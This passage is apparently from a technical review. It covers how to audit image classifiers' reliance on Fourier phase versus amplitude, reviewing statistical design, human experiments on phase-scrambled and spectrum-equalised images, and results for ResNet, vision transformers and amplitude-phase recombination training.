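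In an invented example, a model correctly classifies 90% of intact images, 62% of chimeras with a same-class donor and 58% of chimeras with an other-class donor. The 28-point drop from intact images to same-class chimeras comes from the manipulation, and only the further 4-point drop comes from class information in the amplitudes. An auditor who tested only other-class donors would see a 32-point drop and might conclude that the model relied heavily on amplitude to identify the class. The 28-point drop may still partly reflect reliance on each image's own amplitudes, which is hard to distinguish from a reaction to unfamiliar images.

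The comparison is fair only if same-class and different-class amplitude donors distort the image equally. Photographs of the same class often have similar spectra, so a same-class donor may change the image less. The auditor should therefore choose donors so that the average correlation between a chimera and its phase donor is the same in both groups.

Yıldırım used a related control for phase, exchanging signals inside a network instead of in the image. When one image supplied the phases, 72% of the network's answers matched that image's class. Yıldırım then took the phases from a third image and kept the same amplitude donor. After this change, 76% of the answers matched the third image's class and only 1.4% matched the first's. The same test works for ordinary chimeras. If the answers still match the first image's class after its phases are replaced, something other than the phases must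 have produced them.

### How many images are enough

If the model follows phase in 140 of 1,000 unrelated chimeras, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 14% ± 2.2 points. With only 160 images, the interval for an accuracy of 50% is ± 7.7 points, so a test of that size can detect a collapse in accuracy but not a difference of 4 points.

Testing the same pictures in both conditions gives a more precise estimate of the difference in accuracy. In the control with same-class and other-class amplitude donors, each phase donor should therefore appear once in each condition. Suppose that, of 1,000 phase donors, the model classifies 90 correctly only with the same-class amplitudes and 50 correctly only with the other-class amplitudes. The difference is again 4 points, with an interval from about 1.7 to 6.3. If the auditor had used different photographs in the two conditions, the interval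 would have run from about −0.3 to 8.3, which includes zero.

Results for chimeras that share a donor are not independent. Each source picture appears in many cue-conflict images, and a set of 1,000 chimeras could likewise be made from 100 phase donors, each used ten times. If one photograph is unusually easy to recognise, the model is more likely to recognise it in all ten of its chimeras. With a correlation of 0.3 between results for chimeras that share a phase donor, the 1,000 chimeras would give about as much precision as 270 independent ones, and the interval would grow from ± 2.2 points to ± 4.1. Shared amplitude donors would widen it further.

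The bootstrap can account for this. It draws thousands of random samples from the original data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result for each. The middle 95% of these results form the confidence interval. The auditor should draw photographs rather than chimeras, and weight each chimera by the number of times its phase donor was drawn multiplied by the number of times its amplitude donor was drawn. If each photograph belongs to only one pair, as in Yıldırım's 2,488 pairs, the auditor can draw whole pairs instead. For conclusions about people in general, the auditor should resample the participants too.

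Error consistency requires especially large samples. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. When they applied the bootstrap to the 52 models that Geirhos and colleagues had compared with people in 2021, each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The results still supported the broader finding that people agree more with each other than with the models.

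### Fixing the decision rule beforehand

Many choices in an audit can change the result. The auditor can add or average the probabilities, use 16 categories or all 1,000, and include or exclude donors that the model misclassified. These three choices alone allow eight analyses. If each analysis had a 5% chance of a false alarm and all eight were independent, at least one would give a false alarm 34% of the time. The analyses use the same answers, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above 5%.

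The auditor should write down the main analysis before seeing any answers, including the prompt, how to treat refusals, which conditions to exclude, and which noise level or threshold to compare. Other analyses can then serve as checks. A small pilot with separate photographs can show whether the task is too easy or too hard.

The plan should also state how large an effect would matter. For example, an auditor might decide that class information in the amplitudes is important if it changes accuracy by at least 5 points. In the invented example, the estimate was 4 points and the interval ran from 1.7 to 6.3. The interval excludes zero, so the model does use this information, but it also includes 5, so the audit has not settled whether the effect is important. If the true effect is 4 points, it would take about 5,300 phase donors instead of 1,000 to bring the upper end of the interval down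 to 5.

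## What people can recognise in these images

An auditor needs to know how well people recognise the same kinds of image to say whether a model's dependence on phase is humanlike. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people saw each picture for only a few hundredths of a second. Such short exposures make the task hard enough to reveal small differences and leave little time for deliberate reasoning.

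### Finding animals through phase noise

In 2006, Wichmann and colleagues showed people two photographs side by side for 50 milliseconds and asked which one contained an animal, so guessing would be right half the time. The 700 animal photographs and 700 others, of landscapes, plants and rocks, came from the Corel commercial stock library. Both photographs in a pair had the same amount of phase noise, at one of eight widths from 0 to 180 degrees. Thirteen people saw the photographs in colour and 13 in black and white. Each person gave 50 answers per width and never saw the same photograph twice.

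People's accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a width of 90 degrees. At 120 degrees, where the correlation with the original picture is 0.41, they were right at least 75% of the time. Colour raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points.

The square wave built from fifty waves shows how an edge can survive so much noise. Phase noise of 90 degrees reduces the slope at its edge from 50 to about 32 on average, and noise of 120 degrees reduces it to about 21. The typical slope over the whole cycle stays at 5, so the edge is still by far the steepest point on the line. It becomes indistinguishable from the ripple only as the noise approaches 180 degrees.

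At 180 degrees, people scored just above chance, so the amplitudes alone helped very little in this task. Wichmann and colleagues think people did use them, because a scrambled picture keeps the dominant orientations of the original and viewers could learn from the feedback they got. Scrambling also keeps a picture's average brightness and contrast, which may have helped.

### Why lost contrast does not explain the errors

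Phase noise weakens edges, so people might miss the animals because the edges are too faint. To test this, Wichmann and colleagues had people look for animals in noise-free photographs at five levels of contrast. Lowering the contrast makes edges fainter without breaking or moving them. At 5% of the original contrast people were guessing, and above 25% they were right more than 75% of the time.

The control was necessary because accuracy does not fall in proportion to contrast. People did better with phase noise than a proportional prediction would suggest, but they did better still when the pictures only lost the matching amount of contrast. Without the control, the noise could have seemed to do no special harm. Macé, Delorme and colleagues (2010), in *Spotting animals in natural scenes*, likewise found that people and monkeys could detect animals despite large changes in brightness and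 contrast.

Wichmann and colleagues matched the two conditions with a cosine rule, under which 25% contrast corresponds to phase noise of 151 degrees. The exact formula gives 142 degrees. If lost contrast were the only problem, accuracy should not have fallen to about 75% until at least 142 degrees, but it had already dropped to around that level at 120 degrees.

Phase noise impairs recognition more than the loss of contrast alone would, because it replaces the lost contrast with a random pattern. At 120 degrees, the result is on average equivalent to the original at 41% of its contrast plus a random pattern at 91%, with much the same amplitude spectrum. (The squares of these two fractions add up to one because the total contrast stays the same.) The random pattern breaks up the animal's outlines and creates false ones, whereas a faint photograph leaves the outlines intact.

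### Taking the amplitude differences away

Phase scrambling shows that people can't recognise an image from its amplitudes alone, but they might still use amplitude when the phases are intact. Wichmann, Rosas and Gegenfurtner (2005), in *Rapid animal detection in natural scenes*, describe how Torralba and Oliva detected animals with about 80% accuracy from 16 numbers summarising each picture's power spectrum. People can detect animals so fast that it seemed plausible they were using a crude cue like this.

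Wichmann, Rosas and Gegenfurtner gave 1,476 pictures the same average power spectrum and measured how long people needed to see them. Each picture appeared for 13 to 167 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. Every viewer reached 75% accuracy at about 20 to 30 milliseconds, whether the spectra were original or equalised.

A computer could have used the original spectra. In *Classification of Natural Scenes using Global Image Statistics*, Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2005) reduced the spectra of 11,000 photographs to 48 numbers each, in the same way as the amplitude-only baseline. A linear classifier using these numbers was 70% accurate at separating photographs with animals from those without, and 67% accurate using only two of the numbers, both from the highest frequencies.

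In the doctoral thesis *Classification of Natural Scenes*, Drewes (2006) raised the classifier's accuracy to about 75% and used its output to select "easy" and "difficult" pictures. In a test where people released a button whenever they saw an animal, they were also more accurate on the easy pictures (96.7% correct, compared with 91.2% on the difficult ones) and responded to them about 16 milliseconds faster. These results could mean that people and the classifier were using the same cue.

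Drewes then gave all the pictures the same amplitude spectrum, which removed the information the classifier used. Twelve people repeated the button task with a mixture of original and equalised pictures, and ten others did a version in which they looked towards whichever of two pictures contained an animal. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Task and pictures | Original amplitudes | Equalised amplitudes |
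|---|---|---|
| Button, easy | 95.2 | 90.1 |
| Button, difficult | 90.5 | 81.6 |
| Button, all | 92.7 | 86.0 |
| Eye movement, both pictures easy | 95.3 | 89.2 |
| Eye movement, both pictures difficult | 76.3 | 60.5 |
| Eye movement, all | 85.8 | 76.3 |

The easy pictures stayed easy after they lost the amplitude cue by which Drewes had selected them, so something else that correlated with the cue must have made them easy. Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues (2010) also concluded, in *Animal detection in natural scenes*, that the spectral cue correlates with how easily people classify a picture but does not cause that ease.

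Equalisation lowered accuracy by about 7 points in the button task and 10 in the eye-movement task. This drop may have come from the faint noise that equalisation adds to a picture, rather than from the loss of information about animals in the amplitudes. In *How do amplitude spectra influence rapid animal detection?* (2009), Gaspar and Rousselet separated the two effects by giving each animal picture the amplitudes of another animal picture. Accuracy was about the same as with equalised pictures, according to Crouzet and Thorpe's *Low-Level Cues and Ultra-Fast Face Detection* (2011), so the drop came mainly from the mismatch between a picture's phases and its new amplitudes.

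Girard and Koenig-Robert (2011) found a much larger drop in *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images*. They showed nine people pairs of equalised pictures and asked them to look as quickly as possible at the one with an animal. Only 64% of eye movements went to the correct side, compared with about 90% for original pictures in earlier work. However, the two experiments used different pictures, and many of the animal-free ones in the 2011 study were chosen because they contained conspicuous objects. The viewers in that study also responded faster, after a median of 172 milliseconds instead of 228. A monkey that had done the task with original pictures fell only from 79% to 74% on equalised ones, although it already knew many of the scenes. Equalisation clearly makes fast detection harder, but the 26-point difference between the two groups of people probably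 overestimates its effect.

### How photographers created an amplitude cue

The way professionals photograph animals seems to explain why amplitude predicted which pictures were easy, even if it did not make them easy.

Drewes found that the parts of the Corel pictures most useful to a classifier were around the animal instead of on it. Wildlife photographers work from a distance with long lenses and usually open the aperture wide to get a short exposure. This combination keeps only a thin slice of the scene in focus, so the animal is sharp and the background is blurred. Landscape photographers generally want everything in focus. A classifier can thus detect an "animal" from the lack of fine detail at the top and sides of the picture.

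A test with parts of the pictures hidden confirmed this. A classifier that used local frequency measurements was 77.9% accurate on whole pictures, 74% on the central region alone, and 73.7% on the outer region alone, where there was usually no animal to see. Twelve people scored 84.4%, 78.4% and 53.7% in the same conditions, so the outer region was nearly useless to them.

The blur can also explain why people did better on the pictures that the classifier found easy. Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues suggest that the photographers had in effect separated the animals from their backgrounds, which changed the amplitude spectrum and may also have made the animals easier to spot. Equalising the spectrum would not undo this separation, because it applies a single filter to the whole picture, so a sharp animal stays sharper than the blurred trees behind it.

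Other collections have less of this cue. *How Natural are Natural Scenes?* (Drewes, Huebner and colleagues) compared Corel with a new database from Tübingen. The useful information in Corel was mostly in the upper half of the pictures, away from the centre, while in the Tübingen pictures it was in the centre and along the lower border. The classifier was 78% accurate on Corel and 73% on the Tübingen pictures, while people were 89% accurate on Corel and 81% on the Tübingen pictures.

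Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner (2013), in *Animal Detection in Natural Images*, used a collection of photographs that showed a wide area around each animal, so they could crop an image with an animal and one without from the same scene. The average amplitudes of the two classes differed by less than 12% of a standard deviation, compared with 33% in Corel. People could still detect the animals very quickly.

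An amplitude difference between two classes may therefore reflect photographers' habits more than the appearance of the objects. Learning this difference would improve the score of a model trained on such pictures, so the fact that people ignore it would not show whether the model had used it.

### Evidence that amplitude speeds up recognition

In *Image phase or amplitude?* (2004), Guyader, Chauvin and colleagues argue the opposite, that the amplitude spectrum alone is enough for people to categorise scenes. They used priming, which measures how a picture shown too briefly to see clearly affects the response to the next one. The first picture appeared for 10 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and a moving mask. Then an intact photograph of a beach or a city appeared for 20 milliseconds, and viewers pressed a button if it belonged to the category they were looking for.

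People responded in 379 milliseconds on average when the first picture was intact and came from the same category as the second, and in 397 when the categories differed, an advantage of 18 milliseconds. When the first picture had its original amplitudes but random phases, the times were 395 and 410, an advantage of 15 milliseconds, nearly as large as with the intact picture. When it had its original phases but flat amplitudes, the times were 373 and 375, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

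A second experiment used chimeras of beaches and cities as the first picture. Responses were 17 milliseconds faster when the chimera's amplitudes matched the category of the photograph that followed, even though its phases came from the other category. This effect occurred only for cities with a typical spectrum and disappeared with a more varied set of cities.

These results are good evidence that the visual system registers global amplitude and that this can affect a later decision. They don't show that people can recognise a scene from amplitude alone, because the viewers were responding to an intact photograph. The benefit was about 4% of their response time, and Guyader and colleagues had chosen beaches and cities for their very different amplitude spectra. The lack of an effect from phase is less convincing, because a picture with flat amplitudes consists mostly of fine detail, which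 may be hard to see in 10 milliseconds.

Adaptation experiments suggest the same thing. After looking at a pattern for a while, people become less sensitive to its properties, which can change how they judge the next picture. Loschky and Larson (2008) report in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization, including the Natural/Man-made distinction* that Kaping and colleagues had people adapt to noise with roughly the amplitude spectrum of natural or man-made scenes, and that this biased how they categorised scenes afterwards.

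In *Rapid visual categorization of natural scene contexts with equalized amplitude spectrum*, Joubert and colleagues equalised the amplitude spectra of natural and man-made scenes. Girard and Koenig-Robert describe the effects as a slight drop in accuracy and slower responses. Joubert and colleagues suggest that people may use amplitude to categorise scenes faster, but, as with the animals, some of these effects could come from the distortion that equalisation causes.

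### Loschky and Larson's reply

Loschky and Larson noticed that the experiments in favour of amplitude had all used a simple distinction, either natural against man-made scenes or beaches against cities, which is nearly the same. Perhaps amplitude helped with this coarse distinction but not with telling a street from a highway. If so, people should recognise fully scrambled scenes better when they only have to say "natural" or "man-made".

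Researchers tested 160 students on 256 pictures from eight categories: coasts, forests, mountains, open country, city centres, highways, streets and tall buildings. Each picture appeared for 24 milliseconds, followed by a label, and the student said whether the label matched the picture. Half of the students saw the eight category names as labels, and the other half saw only "natural" and "man-made". Within each half, separate groups of 16 saw the pictures at different levels of phase scrambling.

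The sensitivity measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. For intact pictures, it was 0.97 with the two coarse labels and 0.93 with the eight specific ones. For fully scrambled pictures, it dropped to 0.53 with the coarse labels and 0.62 with the specific ones, so the coarse distinction was harder, which was the opposite of the prediction.

Scrambling reduced accuracy on the coarse distinction between natural and man-made scenes because scrambled pictures tended to look natural to people, whatever they had originally shown. For example, 15 of 16 viewers classified one scrambled tall building as natural. Loschky and Larson attribute this to the loss of sharp edges, which people associate with man-made things. In a two-choice test, such a bias can lower the score even if people pick up some information from the amplitudes, so it is useful that Loschky and Larson also checked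 which specific categories people could tell apart.

With heavily scrambled pictures, people could reliably distinguish only two of the 28 possible pairs in both directions: coasts from tall buildings, and open country from tall buildings. Coasts and open country have mostly horizontal structure, while tall buildings have mostly vertical structure. Amplitude helps with a few pairs of scenes that have opposite orientations, and Guyader and colleagues had chosen one of them, beaches and cities, which is almost the same as the first pair here. This largely reconciles the two studies.

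People failed even though the amplitudes contain enough information to categorise most scenes. Loschky and Larson cite a computer model by Oliva and Torralba that sorted scenes from the same eight categories with 86% accuracy using only global amplitudes, where chance would be 12.5%. Adding information about location raised accuracy to only 92%.

Loschky and Larson conclude that people need localised information, that is, information about where in the picture the contrast is. This doesn't imply that people need exact phases, because amplitudes within small patches also preserve that layout. The experiment rules out global amplitudes alone as the normal basis of scene recognition, but not local amplitudes.

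### Distressing scenes

In *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization*, Rhodes, Ríos and colleagues (2019) asked whether people use amplitude to sense at a glance that a scene is unpleasant. They first trained a classifier on pictures of mutilation, disgusting things and neutral scenes, using 80 amplitude measurements per picture. It distinguished mutilation from neutral scenes with 74.95% accuracy and disgusting things from neutral scenes with 70.36%. These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the classifier's settings using the same pictures, but a broad range of settings gave similar results.

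Ninety students then judged whether scenes were aversive or neutral. Each picture appeared for 33 milliseconds, followed by a mask made from its own texture. One group saw intact pictures. A second saw pictures with amplitudes from another picture of the same category, and a third saw pictures with amplitudes from one of the opposite category. The correct answer was the category of the picture that supplied the phase.

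Both kinds of exchange lowered performance sharply. People were above chance for mutilation and disgust with same-category amplitudes, but at chance for mutilation with opposite-category amplitudes. The difference between the two exchanges was not statistically significant, so most of the loss came from combining mismatched phases and amplitudes, as in Gaspar and Rousselet's experiment with animals.

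For the disgusting pictures, however, people scored significantly below chance when the amplitudes came from the opposite category, so their answers tended to follow the amplitude donor. Distortion can't easily explain this, because both exchanges damaged the edges equally, as measured by phase congruency. Rhodes and colleagues conclude that people don't rely mainly on amplitude, but they can't rule out that it still plays some role. The below-chance score suggests that amplitude can influence people's answers when a short exposure and a mask leave them little other information.

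The same students later rated how unpleasant the pictures were, again after a 33-millisecond exposure but without a mask. They now rated the mutilation and disgust pictures as more unpleasant than the neutral ones in both exchange conditions, and the source of the amplitudes made no reliable difference to the ratings for these two categories. Removing the mask probably gave the students more time to use the phases, but they had also already seen the pictures once.

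### Faces and very fast eye movements

Faces are the clearest case of people using amplitude. Crouzet and Thorpe showed people a face on one side of the screen and a vehicle on the other, and asked them to look at one of the two as fast as possible. People can reliably look towards a face just 100 milliseconds after it appears, which leaves very little time for visual processing.

Twelve people did this task with original pictures, with amplitudes exchanged within a category, and with amplitudes exchanged between faces and vehicles. When the target was a face, they were correct 93.8%, 89.8% and 78.1% of the time, respectively. Exchanging amplitudes within a category lowered accuracy for faces by only 4 points, so distortion was a minor problem. Exchanging them between categories lowered it by another 11.7 points, even though the edges were equally damaged in both conditions. When the target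 was a vehicle, accuracy was 73.6%, 64.3% and 58.5%.

Phase still had more influence than amplitude here. When the amplitudes came from the wrong category, more than three quarters of the eye movements went to the picture with the face's phases. Crouzet and Thorpe also cite work by Honey and colleagues in which fully scrambled faces still attracted fast eye movements. However, people can have this bias in where they look without recognising a face.

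It is unclear why faces differ from animals. Crouzet and Thorpe favour speed as the explanation, because most eye movements in their experiment began within 200 milliseconds, while most in the animal study by Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues took more than 270. But the effect in Crouzet and Thorpe's experiment was not limited to the fastest responses. Their pictures also appeared about 9 degrees from where people were looking, and peripheral vision is poor at locating contours, which could make amplitude relatively more useful. Faces may also have unusually distinctive spectra. A classifier that used only amplitude identified 85% of the faces in this set.

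People can rarely recognise a scene or find an animal from global amplitude alone, even where a simple program can. When phase is also available, the influence of amplitude on people depends on the categories, the exposure time and the kind of response. The experiments changed too many of these at once to separate their effects. An auditor who wants to judge a model against human performance should therefore test people on the images used in the audit, at more than one exposure time.

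## What networks have done in these tests

People's accuracy falls gradually as phase noise increases, and falls a little when every image has the same amplitudes. Researchers have run both tests on neural networks since 2018. Networks have improved a great deal in that time, so each result describes only the models of its time.

### The first comparison

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, on twelve kinds of distortion, including amplitude equalisation and phase noise at seven widths from 0 to 180 degrees. Six people saw the same kinds of greyscale image for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a noise mask, and sorted them into 16 categories.

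People were slightly more accurate than the networks on both kinds of Fourier image. Their lead was much larger on blurred images, rotated images and images with random pixel noise. The networks were nearly as accurate as people on equalised images, where a network that relied only on amplitude would have been at chance, so they must have recognised most of these images using information that depends on phase.

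The wrong answers differed more than the accuracies. ResNet-152 often answered "dog" or "bird" under phase noise, possibly because a program always takes a network's most probable category, so a slightly higher probability for "dog" produces a long run of "dog" answers. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation with ResNet-50 on images with moderate pixel noise. They spread the answers out by drawing each one at random, in proportion to the network's probabilities. By the time the network's answers were as evenly spread as people's, its accuracy had fallen below 10%, compared with 75% for people. The bias was therefore not just a side effect of taking the top answer.

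The networks became less confident as phase noise increased, spreading their probabilities more evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Under strong pixel noise they became more confident again, even though they were nearly always wrong.

All three networks date from 2014 or 2015, and by 2021 newer models did better than people on these images. The main studies of 2021 and 2026 reused the same images. It is unclear from the published description whether the original program gave paired frequencies opposite shifts, as it should have, or the same shift. If it gave them the same shift, the error affects the phase-noise results of all three studies.

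### Networks trained on phase noise

Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on distorted images to test whether this would close the gap. Each network was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the 16 categories, using about a fifth of ImageNet. Nine networks were each trained on one type of image, such as intact colour photographs, blurred images or images with phase noise.

Every network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, and it spread its answers across the categories about as evenly as people did. Training on one distortion rarely improved accuracy on others and sometimes lowered it. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on images with uniform noise, which brightens or darkens every pixel by a random amount. People find the two kinds of noise very similar.

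Training a network on many distortions at once did not enable it to handle a new one. Two further networks, each trained on eight types of image, did well on all eight. But they scored only 11 to 14% on the one type of noise that each had not been trained on, whereas a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

The network trained on phase noise beat people, but the reason is unclear. The training program drew the noise width at random from the seven test levels, so about one training image in seven was fully scrambled. Those images had no edges left, so the network could learn to classify them only by their amplitudes. It may have used amplitudes that people ignore, found faint edges that they miss, or done both. Testing the network on noisy images with equalised amplitudes would distinguish between these explanations.

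An auditor should find out whether a model's training included images with altered phase or amplitude. If it did, a good score on the same kind of image may result from that practice and be weak evidence of how the model handles other images.

### Fifty-two models in 2021

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested a wider range of networks, comparing 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered images. The models included 24 standard convolutional networks, five vision transformers, eight networks that had learned visual features without labels, and several trained on far more than ImageNet's roughly one million photographs. Four new observers saw the phase-noise images and four saw the equalised ones. Each observer gave 1,120 answers.

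The table shows the accuracy and error consistency of some of these models, averaged over all 17 sets.

| Model | Training images | Average accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Large vision transformer | 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
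| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student, a large convolutional network, was almost twice as accurate as AlexNet, but its errors were hardly more like people's. CLIP was less accurate than Noisy Student but made considerably more humanlike errors.

These averages are a poor measure of how models handle changes to phase and amplitude, because only 2 of the 17 image sets are Fourier sets. If a model's accuracy on both fell from 70% to 35%, its average accuracy would fall by only about 4 points. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting texture and shape, people were more robust than the models, and the more accurate models made more humanlike errors. On the other twelve sets, including phase noise and amplitude equalisation, the best models were more accurate than people, but the more accurate models did not make more humanlike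 errors.

The small advantage people had in 2018 had therefore disappeared by 2021, at least when they saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues note that people might do better with more time. But the models that caught up on phase noise did not fail on the same images as people, so their accuracy is not evidence that they use the remaining edges the way people do.

Training data seems to have mattered more than architecture for the overall gains. In a regression across the 52 models, large training sets strongly predicted higher accuracy, while being a transformer had no significant effect of its own. Training data also influenced which images a network got wrong. On images repainted in the style of artworks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.56. Two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a repainted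 version of it, had an error consistency of only 0.09. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks with the same training data learn the same shortcuts.

A preference for shape did not guarantee robustness either. Five of the models were ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, in which the training images are repeatedly given tiny changes designed to fool the network. Networks with more of this training chose shape over texture more often in cue-conflict images, but average accuracy was 50.1% for the network with the most adversarial training, compared with 54.5% for the one with none. An auditor therefore can't use a cue-conflict score to predict how well a model will tolerate phase noise.

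In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) warn against ranking models on a single scale, because a model can predict people's accuracy well but their individual errors badly. They conclude that networks are promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects at a glance.

### A larger gap on animals and vehicles

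De Cesarei and colleagues found a much larger human advantage under phase noise in the same year. Their 14 participants and four fine-tuned networks sorted 576 colour pictures, half of animals and half of vehicles. The table gives the share of random phase in the mixture at which each observer was still 80% correct, and the expected correlation between a picture with that share and the original.

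| Observer | Random phase at 80% correct | 95% confidence interval | Correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.4% | 53.4–60.4% | 0.38 |
| DenseNet-201 | 43.1% | 42.0–44.6% | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50 | 41.9% | 40.3–43.2% | 0.85 |
| VGG-16 | 37.0% | 35.5–38.9% | 0.91 |
| AlexNet | 33.7% | 31.7–35.8% | 0.93 |

This threshold corresponds to phase noise about 56 degrees wide for ResNet-50 and about 124 degrees wide for people. Of the networks, the two newest tolerated the most noise, but their tolerance was much closer to AlexNet's than to people's.

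Several differences between the studies could explain why this gap was much larger than the one in 2018. People saw each picture for 800 milliseconds with no mask after it, four times as long as in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. The most scrambled pictures probably also had lower contrast than the intact ones, which may have hurt the networks more than it hurt people. The networks had adapted to a new task using only about 3,000 photographs, and that task had two categories instead of 16. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but neither gives a general figure for how much more phase noise people can tolerate than networks can.

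De Cesarei and colleagues then asked whether the networks did badly because low frequencies are so much stronger than high ones in ordinary photographs. Early stages of human vision seem to even out this difference, so the researchers whitened every picture before fine-tuning and testing the networks, multiplying its amplitudes by a function that rises with frequency. They used the same function for every picture, so differences in amplitude between pictures remained, unlike in amplitude equalisation.

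Whitening helped the networks recognise high-pass pictures, which keep only fine detail. The high-pass filter removes every wave below a cutoff frequency, and the original networks were 80% correct only with cutoffs up to about 11 to 14 cycles per image. After whitening, this limit rose to 22 cycles for AlexNet and 36 to 38 for the others. People, who saw only unwhitened pictures, were still 80% correct at a cutoff of 65 cycles. Whitening made the networks somewhat worse at recognising blurred pictures.

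Whitening made almost no difference for phase-scrambled pictures, because it changes the strengths of the waves but does not undo their random shifts. The threshold of ResNet-50, for example, went from 41.9% random phase to 39.5%. The small effect also means that the networks' difficulty with phase noise did not come from relying too heavily on strong low frequencies.

These four networks were already several years old in 2021. De Cesarei and colleagues did not test any of the transformers or heavily trained models that beat people on phase noise in the other 2021 study.

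### The revolver and the jigsaw puzzle

The studies so far suggest that networks, at least those up to 2021, depend on phase but tolerate less damage to it than people do. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) claim instead that convolutional networks with ordinary training tend to rely more on amplitude than on phase.

The best-known example from Chen and colleagues is a chimera with the phases of a revolver and the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle. People can still see the revolver, but the network classified the image as a jigsaw puzzle. Chen and colleagues conclude that the amplitudes almost entirely determined the classification of this image. They show the same effect for pairs of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes such as ships and frogs, and for pairs of house-number images, which belonged to none of the classes the network was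 trained on.

The examples show that a network can follow the amplitude donor, but not how often this happens, because Chen and colleagues selected them. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so pairing them up and making two chimeras from each pair would give 10,000 chimeras. A network that followed amplitude in only 2% of them would still produce about 200 examples. The jigsaw puzzle may also be an unusually strong amplitude donor. If its pieces form a regular grid, its amplitudes will be concentrated at a few frequencies, as in woven cloth, and will impose a visible pattern on any picture that receives them.

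Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with filtered spectra. They kept either all of the amplitudes or only those at low, middle or high frequencies, and did the same with the phases. They trained and tested a network on each of the 16 resulting combinations. Accuracy varied more with which amplitudes they kept than with which phases they kept, and they took this as evidence that convolutional networks rely more on amplitude during training.

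A network trained on filtered images learns to use whatever the filter leaves. If it is trained on high-frequency amplitudes alone, for example, it has to use them even if an ordinary network would ignore them. The experiment therefore measures how much useful information each kind of image contains and how easily ResNet-18 can learn it. To find out which information an ordinary network uses, the researchers would have had to train it on intact images and filter only the test images.

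Filtering the amplitudes also removes part of the phase information, because a wave with zero amplitude adds nothing to the picture, whatever its phase. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues replaced every zero amplitude with 1, but how much that helps depends on the scale of the pixel values. In a 32 by 32 pixel image with typical contrast, the root-mean-square amplitude is about 8 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about 2,000 if they run from 0 to 255. An amplitude of 1 is weak on the first scale and practically zero on the second. Removing amplitudes may therefore have reduced accuracy partly by making the phases ineffective.

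Setting the missing phases to a constant keeps those waves in the picture and lines them up at one point. The two filters therefore don't remove comparable amounts of information, so comparing the drops in accuracy can't show which spectrum matters more.

Chen and colleagues also argue that common corruptions such as noise fool networks by changing the high-frequency amplitudes while having little effect on phase. For random noise, this is wrong. If F is an image's coefficient at some frequency and N is the noise at that frequency, the new coefficient is

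F + N = F(1 + N/F).

When the noise's Fourier coefficient N is small compared with the image's coefficient F, the logarithm of the amplitude changes by about the real part of N/F, and the phase changes by about the imaginary part. These parts are equally large on average because the noise has a random phase. Weak noise that changes an amplitude by 10% therefore typically also shifts the phase by about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees. At high frequencies, where photographs have small amplitudes, strong noise can replace the phases almost completely. A network that fails on noisy images may therefore be reacting to the altered phases as much as to the altered amplitudes.

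The results for equalised images are better evidence about ordinary networks, because Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on intact photographs and changed only the test images. If amplitude had been the main cue, the networks would have failed. They may still have used amplitude as a secondary cue, and networks trained on tiny CIFAR-10 images may depend on it more.

### Training on chimeras

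Chen and colleagues proposed a training method, amplitude-phase recombination, that is useful even if their explanation of why networks need it is doubtful. One version swaps the amplitudes of two training images and labels each resulting image with the class of the image that supplied its phase. The amplitudes are then unrelated to the correct label, so relying on them no longer helps the network. The other version combines the amplitude of one altered copy of a photograph with the phase of another, for example copies rotated by different amounts.

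They tested the trained networks on standard sets of corrupted images, with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and low contrast. The table compares their method with ordinary training and with AugMix, an earlier method that blends several altered copies of an image. Lower numbers are better. The CIFAR columns give the percentage of errors, averaged over four networks. The ImageNet score gives ResNet-50's errors on corrupted images relative to AlexNet's, which are set to 100.

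| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted | Errors on intact ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.0% | 55.6% | 80.6 | 23.9% |
| Chimeras of two images | 19.7% | 46.6% | 69.3 | 24.4% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 38.3% | 68.4 | 22.4% |
| Chimeras of one image's copies | 12.2% | 36.8% | 70.5 | 24.5% |
| Both kinds of chimera | 10.0% | 33.9% | 65.0 | 24.4% |

Using both kinds of chimera reduced errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by almost two thirds and barely affected accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs. Some of the second kind's benefit comes from the alterations it uses, which are taken from AugMix. The chimeras of two different images are the cleaner test of the idea, and they reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10 by about a third.

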